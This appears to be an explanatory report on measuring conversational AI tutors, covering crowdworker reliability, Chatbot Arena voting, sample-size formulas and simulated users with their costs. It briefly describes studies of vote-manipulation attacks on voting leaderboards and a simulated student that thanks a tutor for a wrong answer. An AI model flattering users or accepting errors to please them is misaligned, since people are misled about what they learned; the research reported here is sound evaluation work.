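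Some tasks are too demanding for many crowdworkers. When Finch and colleagues offered ABC-Eval on Mechanical Turk, most workers failed the training. Most student volunteers did not turn up. Only a group of 125 annotators, whom the company Surge had picked for their good work on earlier projects, finished a trial set of five conversations within two weeks. They also earned twice as much, so the comparison does not show whether skill or pay made the difference.

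For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants leave users in control of their own decisions, 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 replies, with about five workers per reply. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others, measured by alpha, was 0.32. The researchers reviewed cases where the workers and a language model disagreed, and tended to side with the model. They suggest that the workers may have lacked subject knowledge or spent too little time on each reply.

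Using more raters can partly make up for a lack of expertise. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite work from 2008 in which non-experts' combined judgments were as good as experts' on several language tasks. This works when each person is right more often than not. If most laypeople would accept the wrong dose of a medicine, asking fifty of them makes the wrong answer look more certain.

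### Volunteers and public votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, avoids paying raters by giving the public free access to language models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models, A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors cannot simply vote for a famous brand.

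These votes come from people asking their own questions. Normally only one person votes on each conversation, so inter-rater agreement cannot be measured from the votes alone, and the site relies on a large number of votes instead.

Large numbers of votes make Arena's scores precise, but the best models now differ by very little. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, the leading model in early September 2026 had 1,507 points after 27,189 votes, with a margin of error of 5 points. The runner-up had 1,505. Arena uses a version of the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. With a two-point lead, the first model should win 50.3% of its contests with the second, excluding ties. It should win about 52% against the tenth model, which was at most 15 points behind.

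*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a very small number of votes could change which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena and several similar platforms. This is less alarming if the models were practically tied, since a tiny change in their scores is then enough to change the ranking. It is more serious if someone has a reason to interfere. The same paper cites an experiment in which a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings, and another in which an attacker could work out which model had written an answer even though the names were hidden.

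*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested a vote-manipulation attack in simulations, without touching the real Arena leaderboard. The researchers reported the attack to the Arena team in August 2024 and helped it develop defences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which is otherwise critical of Arena, acknowledges that the site limits votes per IP address, checks for bots and looks for malicious users.

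The main complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. One company tested 27. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. In September 2026, that would have been most of the gap between first and tenth place. New votes after the release would gradually correct the score, but the company would already have received good publicity from it.

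In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised improvements but disputed some of the paper's facts. For example, the paper put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, while LMArena put them at 40.9%. This difference affects the argument that the site favours companies with closed models, but not the advantage a company gains by picking the best of 27 variants.

Even when visitors vote honestly, their votes reflect only the qualities they can judge. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that public preferences reward answers that seem helpful and do much less to penalise false or unsafe ones. For example, a student who asks a tutor for help with logarithms may not know enough to notice a mistake in the explanation.

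### Raters who let a language model do the work

A paid rater can have a language model do the whole task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured how often this seemed to happen in July and August 2025 by running the same five-minute survey on two platforms and recording what participants typed, copied and pasted. Their main warning signs were both copying text from the survey and pasting in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasting as many times as there were written questions, and admitting to using AI.

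These signs of AI use appeared in 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, although both groups were from the US and had approval rates above 98%. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, but a few mistaken classifications are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

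When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist. The rest more often chose a friend or a dead relative.

Between August 2025 and March 2026, Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed people who work with language data. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 reported seeing some that a language model had produced. This figure counts the researchers who noticed such answers, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is among crowdworkers. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey admitted to using AI to fill in parts of it.

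Common defences against AI-written answers work unevenly. Of the researchers who had noticed such answers, 64% treated unusually fast completion as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for everyone else. When Xu and Malkin asked a separate group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no AI use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk appeared to reduce AI use, but 29% of those participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about handling personal data.

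All of these measurements cover written answers, so the number of people who let a model choose their scores is unknown. Suspected AI users answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from everyone else, but they may just have clicked carelessly. They were also more likely to fail a simple comprehension question that the leading models answered correctly, which suggests that at least some of them answered the multiple-choice questions without a model.

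If raters do ask a model for their scores, agreement statistics may not reveal it. Five people who consult the same model could agree more closely than five who read the conversation, so a team might trust bad data because of its high agreement. An interactive rater might also paste the tutor's questions into a chatbot, which turns a supposedly human conversation into one between two models. The team can record typing and look for pasted messages, but it has much less to check when a third-party rater only clicks a number from 1 to 5. Browser agents, which can fill in a form without any copying and pasting, were not widely available when Xu and Malkin collected their data, so the 8% on Prolific may now be too low.

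## How many human-rated conversations a comparison needs

More conversations reduce the random error in each tutor's average score. The number the team needs depends mainly on how small a difference it wants to detect.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose the team collects n conversations with each version of the tutor, each with a different student, and single scores have a standard deviation of σ. Each average then has a variance of σ²/n. The variances of two independent averages add up, so the standard error of the difference, which is its typical random error, is

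SE = √(2σ²/n)

In a test at the 5% level, the team declares a winner only if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good tutors would differ by that much in one study out of twenty. If one tutor really is better by δ, the observed difference varies around δ. It passes the threshold in 80% of studies if δ is 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 standard errors in total. Solving for n gives

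n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ² / δ²

If ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, detecting a half-point difference between two tutors takes 252 conversations per tutor, or 504 in all. At $5.33 each, the lower of the two prices reported for SimulatorArena's tutoring conversations, they cost about $2,690. With the fees, unusable conversations and fixed costs in the team's own budget, the total is closer to $5,800.

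Because the formula divides by δ², halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of conversations needed. A quarter-point difference takes 1,005 conversations per tutor and costs about $10,700 at the same price. Raising power from 80% to 90% costs less than halving the difference. For the half-point difference, it increases the requirement from 252 to 337 conversations per tutor.

Researchers often express a difference in standard deviations, as Cohen's d (δ/σ). The team's half-point difference is a d of 0.25. *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's way of speaking affects people, puts typical effects of style on trust and satisfaction between 0.25 and 0.40, so the team's target is realistic. That study had 470 participants in three groups, which by the formula is enough to detect a d of about 0.32 between two groups, but not the smallest effects in the range.

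The standard deviation of 2 is an assumption that the team should check in a pilot. In the chatbot ratings that Smith and colleagues collected on a scale from 1 to 5, standard deviations ranged from 0.8 to 1.3, which is equivalent to 1.8 to 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 10. With a standard deviation of 2.9, detecting the half-point difference would take about 530 conversations per tutor.

A team that stops at 50 conversations per tutor has only a 24% chance of detecting a half-point advantage. Any significant difference it does find will be at least 0.78 points, which overstates the true advantage by more than half. If it finds a difference of 0.2 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.58 to 0.98. The team could report no significant difference, but it would be wrong to conclude that the tutors are equally good.

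### Sample sizes for pairwise comparisons

If raters choose between two conversations instead of scoring each one, the relevant quantity is the margin m, the amount by which the better tutor's win rate exceeds 50%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the corresponding formula, which at 80% power comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4m²) ≈ 1.96 / m²

A half-point advantage with a standard deviation of 2 means that a random conversation with the better tutor would outscore a random conversation with the other about 57% of the time. Detecting a 57% win rate takes about 400 comparisons, or 800 conversations if the team uses each one once. That is more than the 504 it needs with scores, because a comparison records which tutor won but not by how much. If seeing both conversations together helped raters notice differences and raised the win rate to 60%, about 200 comparisons,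 or 400 conversations, would be enough.

The team could also reuse conversations. Twenty conversations with each tutor can form 400 different pairs, and Smith and colleagues included this saving in their cost estimates. But the result would still depend on those 40 conversations. If the twenty students using version B happened to get easy problems, adding raters would not correct for that.

Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of models that had each received at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. Six pairs had win rates between 40% and 60%, and a typical one of these needed about 500 votes for 90% power. Near-ties were more common on a platform for comparing code, where 41% of pairs fell in that range.

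Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments before the full study. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in 50 judgments implies a full study of about 730. But a win rate from 50 judgments has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The true rate could easily be 50%, in which case no sample would be large enough, or 65%, which would take only about 120 judgments. A pilot this small can detect a very large difference, but it can't reliably show how many judgments are needed to detect a small one. It is safer for the team to decide what difference would change its choice of tutor and choose a sample large enough to detect it.

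### When one person rates several conversations

Recruiting 504 students takes time, so the team might ask each student for five conversations. The trouble is that one person's scores resemble each other: a strict student gives five low ones. If the correlation between two scores from the same person is ρ, and each person has m conversations with the same tutor, the requirement rises by a factor of

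1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With five conversations and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and the team needs 454 conversations per tutor instead of 252.

Having each student meet both tutors removes much of this problem. A strict student lowers both averages equally, so the strictness cancels out. If students differed only in strictness, the factor would be 1 − ρ, or 0.8, and the study would be smaller than one with a new student for every conversation. But if students also differ in taste, with confident students preferring version B and beginners preferring version A, the result still depends on which students take part. The last row of the table assumes that such preferences account for a quarter of the correlation.

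| Design | Conversations per tutor | Students | Cost at $5.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation per student | 252 | 504 | $2,690 |
| Five per student, all with one tutor | 455 | 182 | $4,850 |
| One with each tutor | 202 | 202 | $2,150 |
| Five with each tutor, same taste | 205 | 41 | $2,190 |
| Five with each tutor, different tastes | 265 | 53 | $2,820 |

Ten tutoring sessions take more than three hours, and a student who has just used one tutor may judge the next one differently. Giving each student one session with each tutor, in random order, avoids most of the fatigue. The student should work on a new problem each time, but both tutors should face the same set of problems across the whole study. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proves that using the same items for every model minimises the variance of the difference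 between their scores, provided that a hard item lowers every model's score equally.

If the team used the five-conversation design with one tutor per student but analysed the scores as independent, it would declare a false winner about 14% of the time when testing at the 5% level. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, about one test in three will show a significant difference between equally good models.

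Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect on social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. They simulated comparisons between a model that matched the human ratings and a slightly worse one. When they accounted for the fact that the same people had rated every comment in a batch, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 1,000 on some measures and to 2,500 on others.

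The simplest protection is to count people instead of ratings. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, did this for its 34 participants, although each had chosen between two responses several times. Thirty-four people are enough to detect a preference of about 74%, but detecting one of 57% would take around 400 people. Counting each person once is cautious, since several choices by one person contain more information than one.

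A study with many conversations can therefore still have too few users to detect small effects. *MemUse* had 1,270 sessions from 29 users, which gave it 84.5% power to detect a d of 0.25 but only 20.9% for a d of 0.10. The paper estimates that detecting the smaller effect would take about 70 users. By the inverse-square rule, 80% power would take about 160, if each user contributed as many sessions as before.

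### More conversations or more raters

A student can give a first-hand opinion of a session only once, but any number of third-party raters can score the transcript. Suppose true quality varies between conversations with variance σ_c², and ratings of the same conversation vary with variance σ_r². With n conversations and k ratings of each, the variance of a tutor's average is

σ_c²/n + σ_r²/(n·k)

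More raters reduce only the second term, while more conversations reduce both. For a fixed number of ratings, it is therefore best to rate every conversation once, as Zouhar and colleagues prove. But their proof treats the cost of producing another item as negligible, which is reasonable for machine translation, their own subject, and wrong for a tutoring session that someone is paid to hold. If holding a conversation costs C and rating it costs R, the best number of raters is

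k = √( (C/R) · (σ_r²/σ_c²) )

In the film recommendation study, one satisfaction rating had a reliability of 0.30, which makes σ_r² about 2.3 times σ_c². If that ratio also held for tutoring, and a session cost $6 and a rating 56 cents, five raters per conversation would be best. The team could then detect its half-point difference with 111 conversations per tutor instead of the 252 needed with one rater, and the total cost of sessions and ratings would fall from about $3,300 to $1,950. A tutoring transcript probably takes longer to read than a film dialogue, which would favour fewer raters. If a physician charges $45 to read a conversation that cost $7.50 to hold, one rater per conversation is best.

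This calculation is for estimating an average. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how many ratings it takes to tell which of two models better reproduces human judgments. They fitted a simulation to five sets of human ratings, including 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. In the simulation, one model's ratings came from the same distribution as people's, while the other's were partly random. They divided totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings in different ways and looked for the smallest total that gave a significant result.

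For the chatbot conversations, comparing the models with the majority vote required at least 1,000 ratings, with one rating per conversation. For comparisons with the full spread of opinion, 500 ratings were enough, with 80 raters per conversation. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise this as a rule to add items for majority votes and add raters for the range of opinion. They also argue that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

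The second budget covers only about six conversations, which were enough because the simulation made the worse model slightly random on every conversation. A real tutor might explain fractions well and fail at logarithms, and six sessions could miss that failure however many people read them. The rule for majority votes is also uncertain. When Pandita and colleagues (2026) resampled the actual ratings of the same chatbot conversations, the smallest sufficient budget for majority votes was 5,000, with 40 raters per conversation.

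The total number of ratings needed also varies greatly between kinds of material. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the smallest sufficient total ranged from 200 ratings for one dataset to 20,000 for another. For the two tutors, the team can use the formula with variances from its own pilot. It would need many raters per session only if it wanted to know how opinions differ, for example how many readers find a hint patronising.

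### Stopping early

So far, the team has fixed the number of conversations in advance. If it instead ran an ordinary significance test every day and stopped at the first significant result, it would have many chances to find a difference by luck, and its rate of false winners would rise well above 5%.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that remains valid however often the team checks the results. It works like a series of bets. To bet that raters will prefer version B 70% of the time, the team starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.4 whenever a rater picks B, and multiplies it by 0.6 whenever a rater picks A. If B is no better than A, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the team can stop and declare B the winner if the stake reaches that level. The team also tracks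 a second stake, which grows when raters pick A.

If B's true win rate is 70%, the betting test takes just under 40 comparisons on average, compared with about 50 for a fixed study with 80% power. The saving depends on betting well. In practice, the team doesn't know the win rate and has to adjust its bets as the judgments come in, which requires some extra comparisons.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that they could rank a group of models with 7 to 22% of the full evaluation budget. Much of that saving comes from choosing which models to compare next and from having a language model predict which prompts will produce a clear preference. Lee proves that choosing prompts cannot help much when all kinds of prompts are about equally informative, and finds that most comparisons on Chatbot Arena are close to that case. The results are compatible because Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues'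 method gains from prompt selection only when some prompts separate the models better than others. A team with two tutors cannot choose which models to compare, so it should expect a smaller saving. Automated scores can also reduce the number of human ratings needed, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows how to calculate the reduction.

### Five rating methods compared in 2022

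How people rate conversations can affect the required sample size as much as any of these choices. Smith and colleagues compared five methods on chatbots from the BlenderBot family. In two, a crowdworker chatted with one chatbot, marked each reply as good or not, and scored the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. In another, the worker saw replies from two chatbots at every turn and picked one. In the remaining two, workers compared two finished conversations, either chats with people or "self-chats" in which a chatbot wrote both sides.

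Every conversation had six messages from each side. In the live chats, the worker played a character described in two sentences. Workers judged which chatbot they would prefer to talk to, which sounded more human and which was more interesting.

The researchers compared the full BlenderBot, which had 2.7 billion parameters and a minimum reply length, with three variants. One had no minimum length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one was trained on Reddit posts but not later on dialogue. They expected the full version to be better than each variant, so they took a higher win rate to mean that the method was more sensitive. The table gives the range of the full version's win rates across the three questions.

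| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a reply at every turn | 74–84% | 49–55% | 85–93% |
| Compare two chats with people | 77–85% | 56–61% | 54–70% |
| Compare two self-chats | 73–83% | 55–57% | 61–66% |
| Mark each reply of one chatbot | 52–60% | 52–59% | 60–64% |
| Score one chatbot at the end | 58–65% | 60–66% | 70–73% |

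No method was best for every comparison. Smith and colleagues suggest that differences in length were easy to notice when workers saw both chatbots side by side. The chatbot without dialogue training often wrote replies that did not fit the conversation, which was obvious to a worker who had just written the previous message but less so to someone reading a transcript. The large and small models differed more subtly, and scores for whole conversations distinguished them slightly better than judgments of single replies.

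These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. They also chose the scoring that gave the methods based on single replies their highest win rates, leaving out first replies and counting each conversation as a win for whichever chatbot did better overall. With every reply counted equally, the highest figure for preference falls from 93% to 80%. First replies mattered in one comparison, where the large model won only 26 to 31% of them against the small one, possibly because it said hello less often.

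A higher win rate is also not always a more accurate measure of which version is better. Workers often said they chose the longer replies for their information and detail. If version A of the tutor writes long explanations and version B asks short questions, a side-by-side comparison could make A look better even if students learn more from B.

For one pair of chatbots and all three questions, choosing replies took about 17 hours of workers' time and comparing conversations took about 18. Rating the two chatbots separately took about 9 hours, because workers answered all three questions in the same chat, but the scores they gave at the end were less repeatable. Across 45-minute blocks of ratings, win rates from final scores had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 percentage points, compared with 8 to 11 for choosing replies. Final scores varied more partly because each conversation produced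 only one.

A chatbot's scores also depended heavily on the day of the study, perhaps because different workers were available, so Smith and colleagues tested all four chatbots at the same time. If average scores drift by 0.3 points between Monday and Friday, a team that tests version A on Monday and version B on Friday biases its comparison by 0.3 points. Randomly assigning each new student to one of the two tutor versions avoids this bias.

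Self-chats gave results close to those from chats with people, and nobody had to be paid to chat. Smith and colleagues still advise scepticism, because no person guides the conversation. Each chatbot also talks to a different partner, a copy of itself, so one that asks good questions may get credit for the interesting answers its copy gives. The method suits small talk better than tutoring, because two copies of version B would each ask the other for a first idea, and neither would be a student who needed help.

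Smith and colleagues tested only three pairs and wanted many more before drawing general conclusions. Later evidence gives some support to the idea that the method affects how easily a difference shows. Lee compared Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, with MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set. For the same pairs of models, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena. Lee concludes that fixed prompts make differences easier to detect. However, the median margin in Lee's results was 29 percentage points on MT-Bench and 32 on Arena. These medians come from different pairs of models, so they do not show which method makes differences easier to detect.

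Differences between newer assistants may be small. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) tested methods meant to help language models infer what people think and want. It had 100 participants, more than its power analysis required to detect a weak but consistent preference, and found no strong, consistent preference among the methods. If the two tutors are that close, showing which is better could take thousands of conversations, and the team would lose little by shipping whichever is cheaper to run.

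## How a simulated user works and what it costs

A team that needs many conversations can have a language model play the student for a few cents per conversation, which is cheaper than using real students. The team still has to check whether the simulated students favour the same tutor as real ones, and that check can cost far more than the simulated conversations.

### One conversation, step by step

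A short program runs the conversation. It gives a language model a role, a goal and some private information, and prompts it for an opening message. For tutoring, Dou and colleagues told the model to act as a student who could do basic arithmetic but was struggling with a given problem, and who might make mistakes. The program passes the message to the tutor, adds the reply to the transcript, and sends the whole transcript back to the simulated student for the next message.

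In symbols, the user's message u_t and the assistant's reply a_t at turn t come from two probability distributions:

u_t ~ P_user( · | I, S, H_{t−1})

a_t ~ P_assistant( · | H_{t−1}, u_t)

Here H_{t−1} is the conversation so far, I is the user's private information, and S describes how the user writes. The assistant has its own instructions and sees only what the user reveals of I and S in the conversation.

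The loop needs a stopping rule. Dou and colleagues' simulated student writes "terminate conversation" once it has solved the problem, has nothing more to ask or is making no progress. Many programs also limit the number of turns. For example, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) allows six. A limit is useful because models often fail to stop when they should. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol signalled the end in only half of its conversations as a user, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 22%.

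But the limit can also affect the comparison. Version B's opening questions take up turns, so a six-turn limit could cut off more of its sessions before the student reaches an answer.

When the conversation ends, an automated rater reads the transcript and scores it. Dou and colleagues' rater gives the tutor 1 to 10 points and is instructed to use the student's feedback and questions to gauge how helpful the tutor was. A simulated student who is too easily satisfied can therefore raise the score.

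One of their transcripts shows how this might happen. The problem was to find how many pairs of positive integers have a harmonic mean of 20. The tutor, GPT-4 Turbo, made an algebra mistake, and the simulated student followed it to three pairs whose harmonic mean is 10, not 20. In its next message, the student thanked the tutor and wrote that it felt much more confident. A real person given the same problem and tutor first asked what a harmonic mean was, and later objected that two separate variables could not be the same number.

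### What only the user knows

In the document-writing half of SimulatorArena, the simulated user holds notes that a real participant made before writing, such as what a colleague did to deserve a thank-you letter. The simulated user is instructed to share these notes gradually, because an assistant that already had them couldn't show that it asks good questions. If the assistant doesn't ask for the details it needs, its letter will be vague.

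Tutoring is harder to simulate, because the tutor already has the problem and the student's private information is mostly what the student does not understand. The language model playing the student may be able to solve the problem easily. If version B asks "What would you try first?", the simulated student might immediately give the correct first step, making the question look more effective than it is.

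Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested for a similar lapse in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They had a simulated user ask a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. A good simulated user should not then supply it. Models trained to write like users stayed in their role better than assistant models that were only instructed to do so.

The goal also needs the right amount of detail. Naous and colleagues found that a model with no goal was hard to steer towards a task, while one given every detail repeated its instructions. They settled on a summary of what the user wanted, without the specifics. Even so, prompted models tend to reveal too much at once, which leaves the assistant fewer useful questions to ask. In Gul and colleagues' comparison, real users gave 56% of the information about their task in the first message, while two prompted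 models gave 70 to 77%.

A simulated user that reveals too much can hide a fault in the assistant. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea et al., 2026) describes a simulated customer who wanted to return an item. When the customer gave only the order number, the shop's assistant wrongly concluded that the order did not exist. Another simulated customer, who had clicked through the account pages to find the number, volunteered other account details along with it. The return went through, so that test missed the fault.

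### SimulatorArena's simulated users

Dou and colleagues compared eleven versions of a simulated user, mostly using GPT-4o. The simplest had only a plain prompt. The next version reasoned about what to say before each message, without showing its reasoning to the assistant. This simulated user's messages were long and polite, so other versions added a length limit, a user profile or both.

The length limit was a range based on a real conversation. If a participant's messages had been 3 to 43 words long, the simulated user's had to be 1 to 45 words.

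To build the profiles, GPT-4o read each real conversation and recorded up to three kinds of information:

- **Knowledge or preferences:** how well a student understood each concept in the problem, or what tone and structure a writer wanted.
- **Writing style:** spelling, grammar, slang and, for students, mathematical notation.
- **Interaction style:** how often the person asked for clarification, how thoroughly they answered questions, and how they showed confidence or frustration.

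The researchers came up with some of these attributes. GPT-4o suggested others after comparing ten real conversations with simulated ones and listing the signs that a user was simulated.

The table shows the main results. The profile row uses the version Dou and colleagues judged best for each task, which was interaction style for tutoring and a full profile for documents. The correlations are Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

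| Simulated user | Words per message, tutoring | Cost | Correlation with people | Words per message, documents | Cost | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 87.6 | $0.02 | 0.55 | 77.5 | $0.05 | 0.26 |
| With reasoning | 89.5 | $0.06 | 0.61 | 123.9 | $0.14 | 0.55 |
| Reasoning and length limit | 21.4 | $0.06 | 0.66 | 30.5 | $0.17 | 0.71 |
| Reasoning and profile | 23.5 | $0.09 | 0.77 | 58.2 | $0.10 | 0.70 |
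| Real people | 15.5 | $5.33 | – | 32.6 | $6.50 | – |

Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. But the length limit alone did just as well for documents, so a team could try a limit before building profiles with dozens of attributes.

Sounding human also didn't guarantee useful scores. In tutoring, GPT-4o had the most trouble telling simulated students from real ones when the simulated students had a length limit and a writing-style profile, but the correlation for that version was only 0.63. Spelling mistakes may make a message look real without changing how the tutor responds, while repeated requests for clarification change the whole session.

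### What the correlations measure

The correlations in the table are between group averages, not individual conversations. Dou and colleagues divided the conversations into 27 groups averaging about 16 conversations each, with one group for each combination of nine assistants and three difficulty levels or document types. They checked whether the groups that people rated highly also did well with simulated users.

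The paper's appendix gives the correlations for single conversations and for the nine assistants as well:

| Task and simulated user | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, reasoning only | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Tutoring, with profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Documents, reasoning only | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents, with profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

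A correlation of 0.36 is too low for a simulated conversation to show much about how a particular student's session went. The correlations for groups are higher because averaging removes much of the randomness.

The last column matters most to a team choosing a tutor, and adding a profile did not improve that result. Nine assistants form 36 pairs. In tutoring, the simulated student without a profile matched people's ordering on 34 pairs, and the one with a profile matched it on 31. With so few assistants, the difference may well be due to chance, but these results give no reason to pay for profiles if the only aim is to rank tutors.

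The low rank correlations for documents are not as bad as they look, because people scored seven of the nine assistants almost the same, with averages between 8.45 and 8.82 from 51 conversations each. If people rated those seven again, the order might well change, so no simulated user could be expected to reproduce it. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores instead of their ranks, was 0.93 for the simulated user with a profile, mostly because it and the human raters both gave low scores to the two weak assistants.

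The improvement from profiles is also less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The 27 groups include three for each assistant, so they are not 27 independent results. Even if they were, a correlation of 0.77 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.89. Dou and colleagues also tested the best profile after trying several, which favours a profile that scored well by chance.

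Another problem is that each profile came from the conversation whose rating the simulation was meant to predict. If a poor tutor frustrated a student, the profile could describe the student as frustrated, and the simulated student would then start out frustrated with the same tutor. A team testing a new tutor has no such conversations to build profiles from. Dou and colleagues avoided the problem when they later compared 18 assistants, because they used the same set of profiles for every assistant.

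Some of the remaining disagreement comes from GPT-4o's scoring. When it scored the real tutoring conversations, its ratings correlated at 0.83 with people's across the same 27 groups. Simulated students scored by the same model could hardly do much better, and their correlation of 0.77 is already close.

### Why long conversations cost more

Developers pay for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A token of output, the text the model generates, usually costs several times as much as a token of input, the text sent to the model. The model does not itself store earlier turns, so the program resends the whole conversation with each new turn.

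If every exchange adds m tokens, the model reads none of the conversation before the first message, m tokens before the second, 2m before the third, and so on. Over T turns, that comes to

m · (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1)) = m · T(T − 1) / 2

The total is 28m for 8 turns and 120m for 16, so doubling the number of turns more than quadruples the rereading. Both the tutor and the simulated student reread the conversation.

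To estimate the cost at late-2026 prices, we can assume a tutoring session like those in SimulatorArena, with 8 turns, 30 tokens in each student message and 450 in each tutor reply. The simulated student has 1,000 tokens of instructions and writes 100 tokens of reasoning before each message. The tutor has 500 tokens of instructions. The rater then reads 600 tokens of instructions and the transcript, and writes a 400-token verdict.

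| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost at $2 and $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated student | 21,440 | 1,040 | $0.053 |
| Tutor | 17,680 | 3,600 | $0.071 |
| Automated rater | 4,440 | 400 | $0.013 |
| Total | 43,560 | 5,040 | $0.138 |

Those prices are for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic's *Pricing*, and GPT-6.1 Sol, from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The simulated student costs 5.3 cents, somewhat less than the 9 cents Dou and colleagues reported for the version with a profile. Their figure probably excludes the tutor and the rater, which together cost more than the student here.

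The choice of model matters much more than any of these details. With the same model in all three roles, the session would cost:

| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.007 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.55 |
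| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.69 |

If the tutor wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the session would cost another 8 cents at Sonnet's prices.

With 30 turns instead of 8, the Sonnet session would cost about $1.14, which is eight times the price for less than four times the turns. Most of the increase is avoidable because the provider can store text the model has already read. Anthropic charges 25% extra to store text for five minutes, but then only 5% of the normal price for Sonnet 5.5 to reread it. If all the repeated text qualified, the 30-turn session would cost about 32 cents and the 8-turn session about 8 cents. Anthropic also halves the price of work that can wait, such as the rater's, which requires only finished transcripts.

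Simulated users cost much more when they operate a website. In Lu and colleagues' shopping tests with GPT-5.4, a simulated customer needed about 500 tokens per turn when it got information directly from the shop's software, but 80,000 when it had to read and click through web pages. At $2 per million tokens, and assuming nearly all were input tokens, ten turns would cost about a cent in the first case and $1.60 in the second. A customer that could do both used 69,000 tokens per turn and exposed 79 distinct faults in the shop's assistant, against 64 for the one that used only the shop's software. Finding the extra faults may be worth the money when testing a website, but testing a maths tutor that only exchanges messages doesn't require a simulated user that can browse.

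### Paying for the check

A price of 14 cents per conversation leaves out the cost of finding out whether the simulated users are any good. For that, a team needs real conversations to compare them with. If it spends $10,000 on them, as Dou and colleagues did, simulation starts to save money after

N = V / (h − s)

conversations, where V is the cost of the check, h is the cost of a conversation rated by a person, and s is the cost of a simulated one. With s at 10 cents and h at $5.33, the reported human cost of a tutoring session, N is about 1,900. With h at $11, the study's full cost per conversation, N is a more realistic 900. At the $9.52 that an additional usable conversation would cost the team with the two tutors, N is about 1,060.

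The team calculated earlier that detecting a half-point difference between two tutors takes 504 conversations, so the check would pay for itself after two to four comparisons of that size. A team that plans only one comparison would do better to spend the money on people.

This calculation assumes that a simulated conversation can fully replace a real one, which is false if the simulated students are biased. However, if the team already needed 500 real conversations to choose between its current tutors, it could also use them to check the simulator and pay only for any additional ones.

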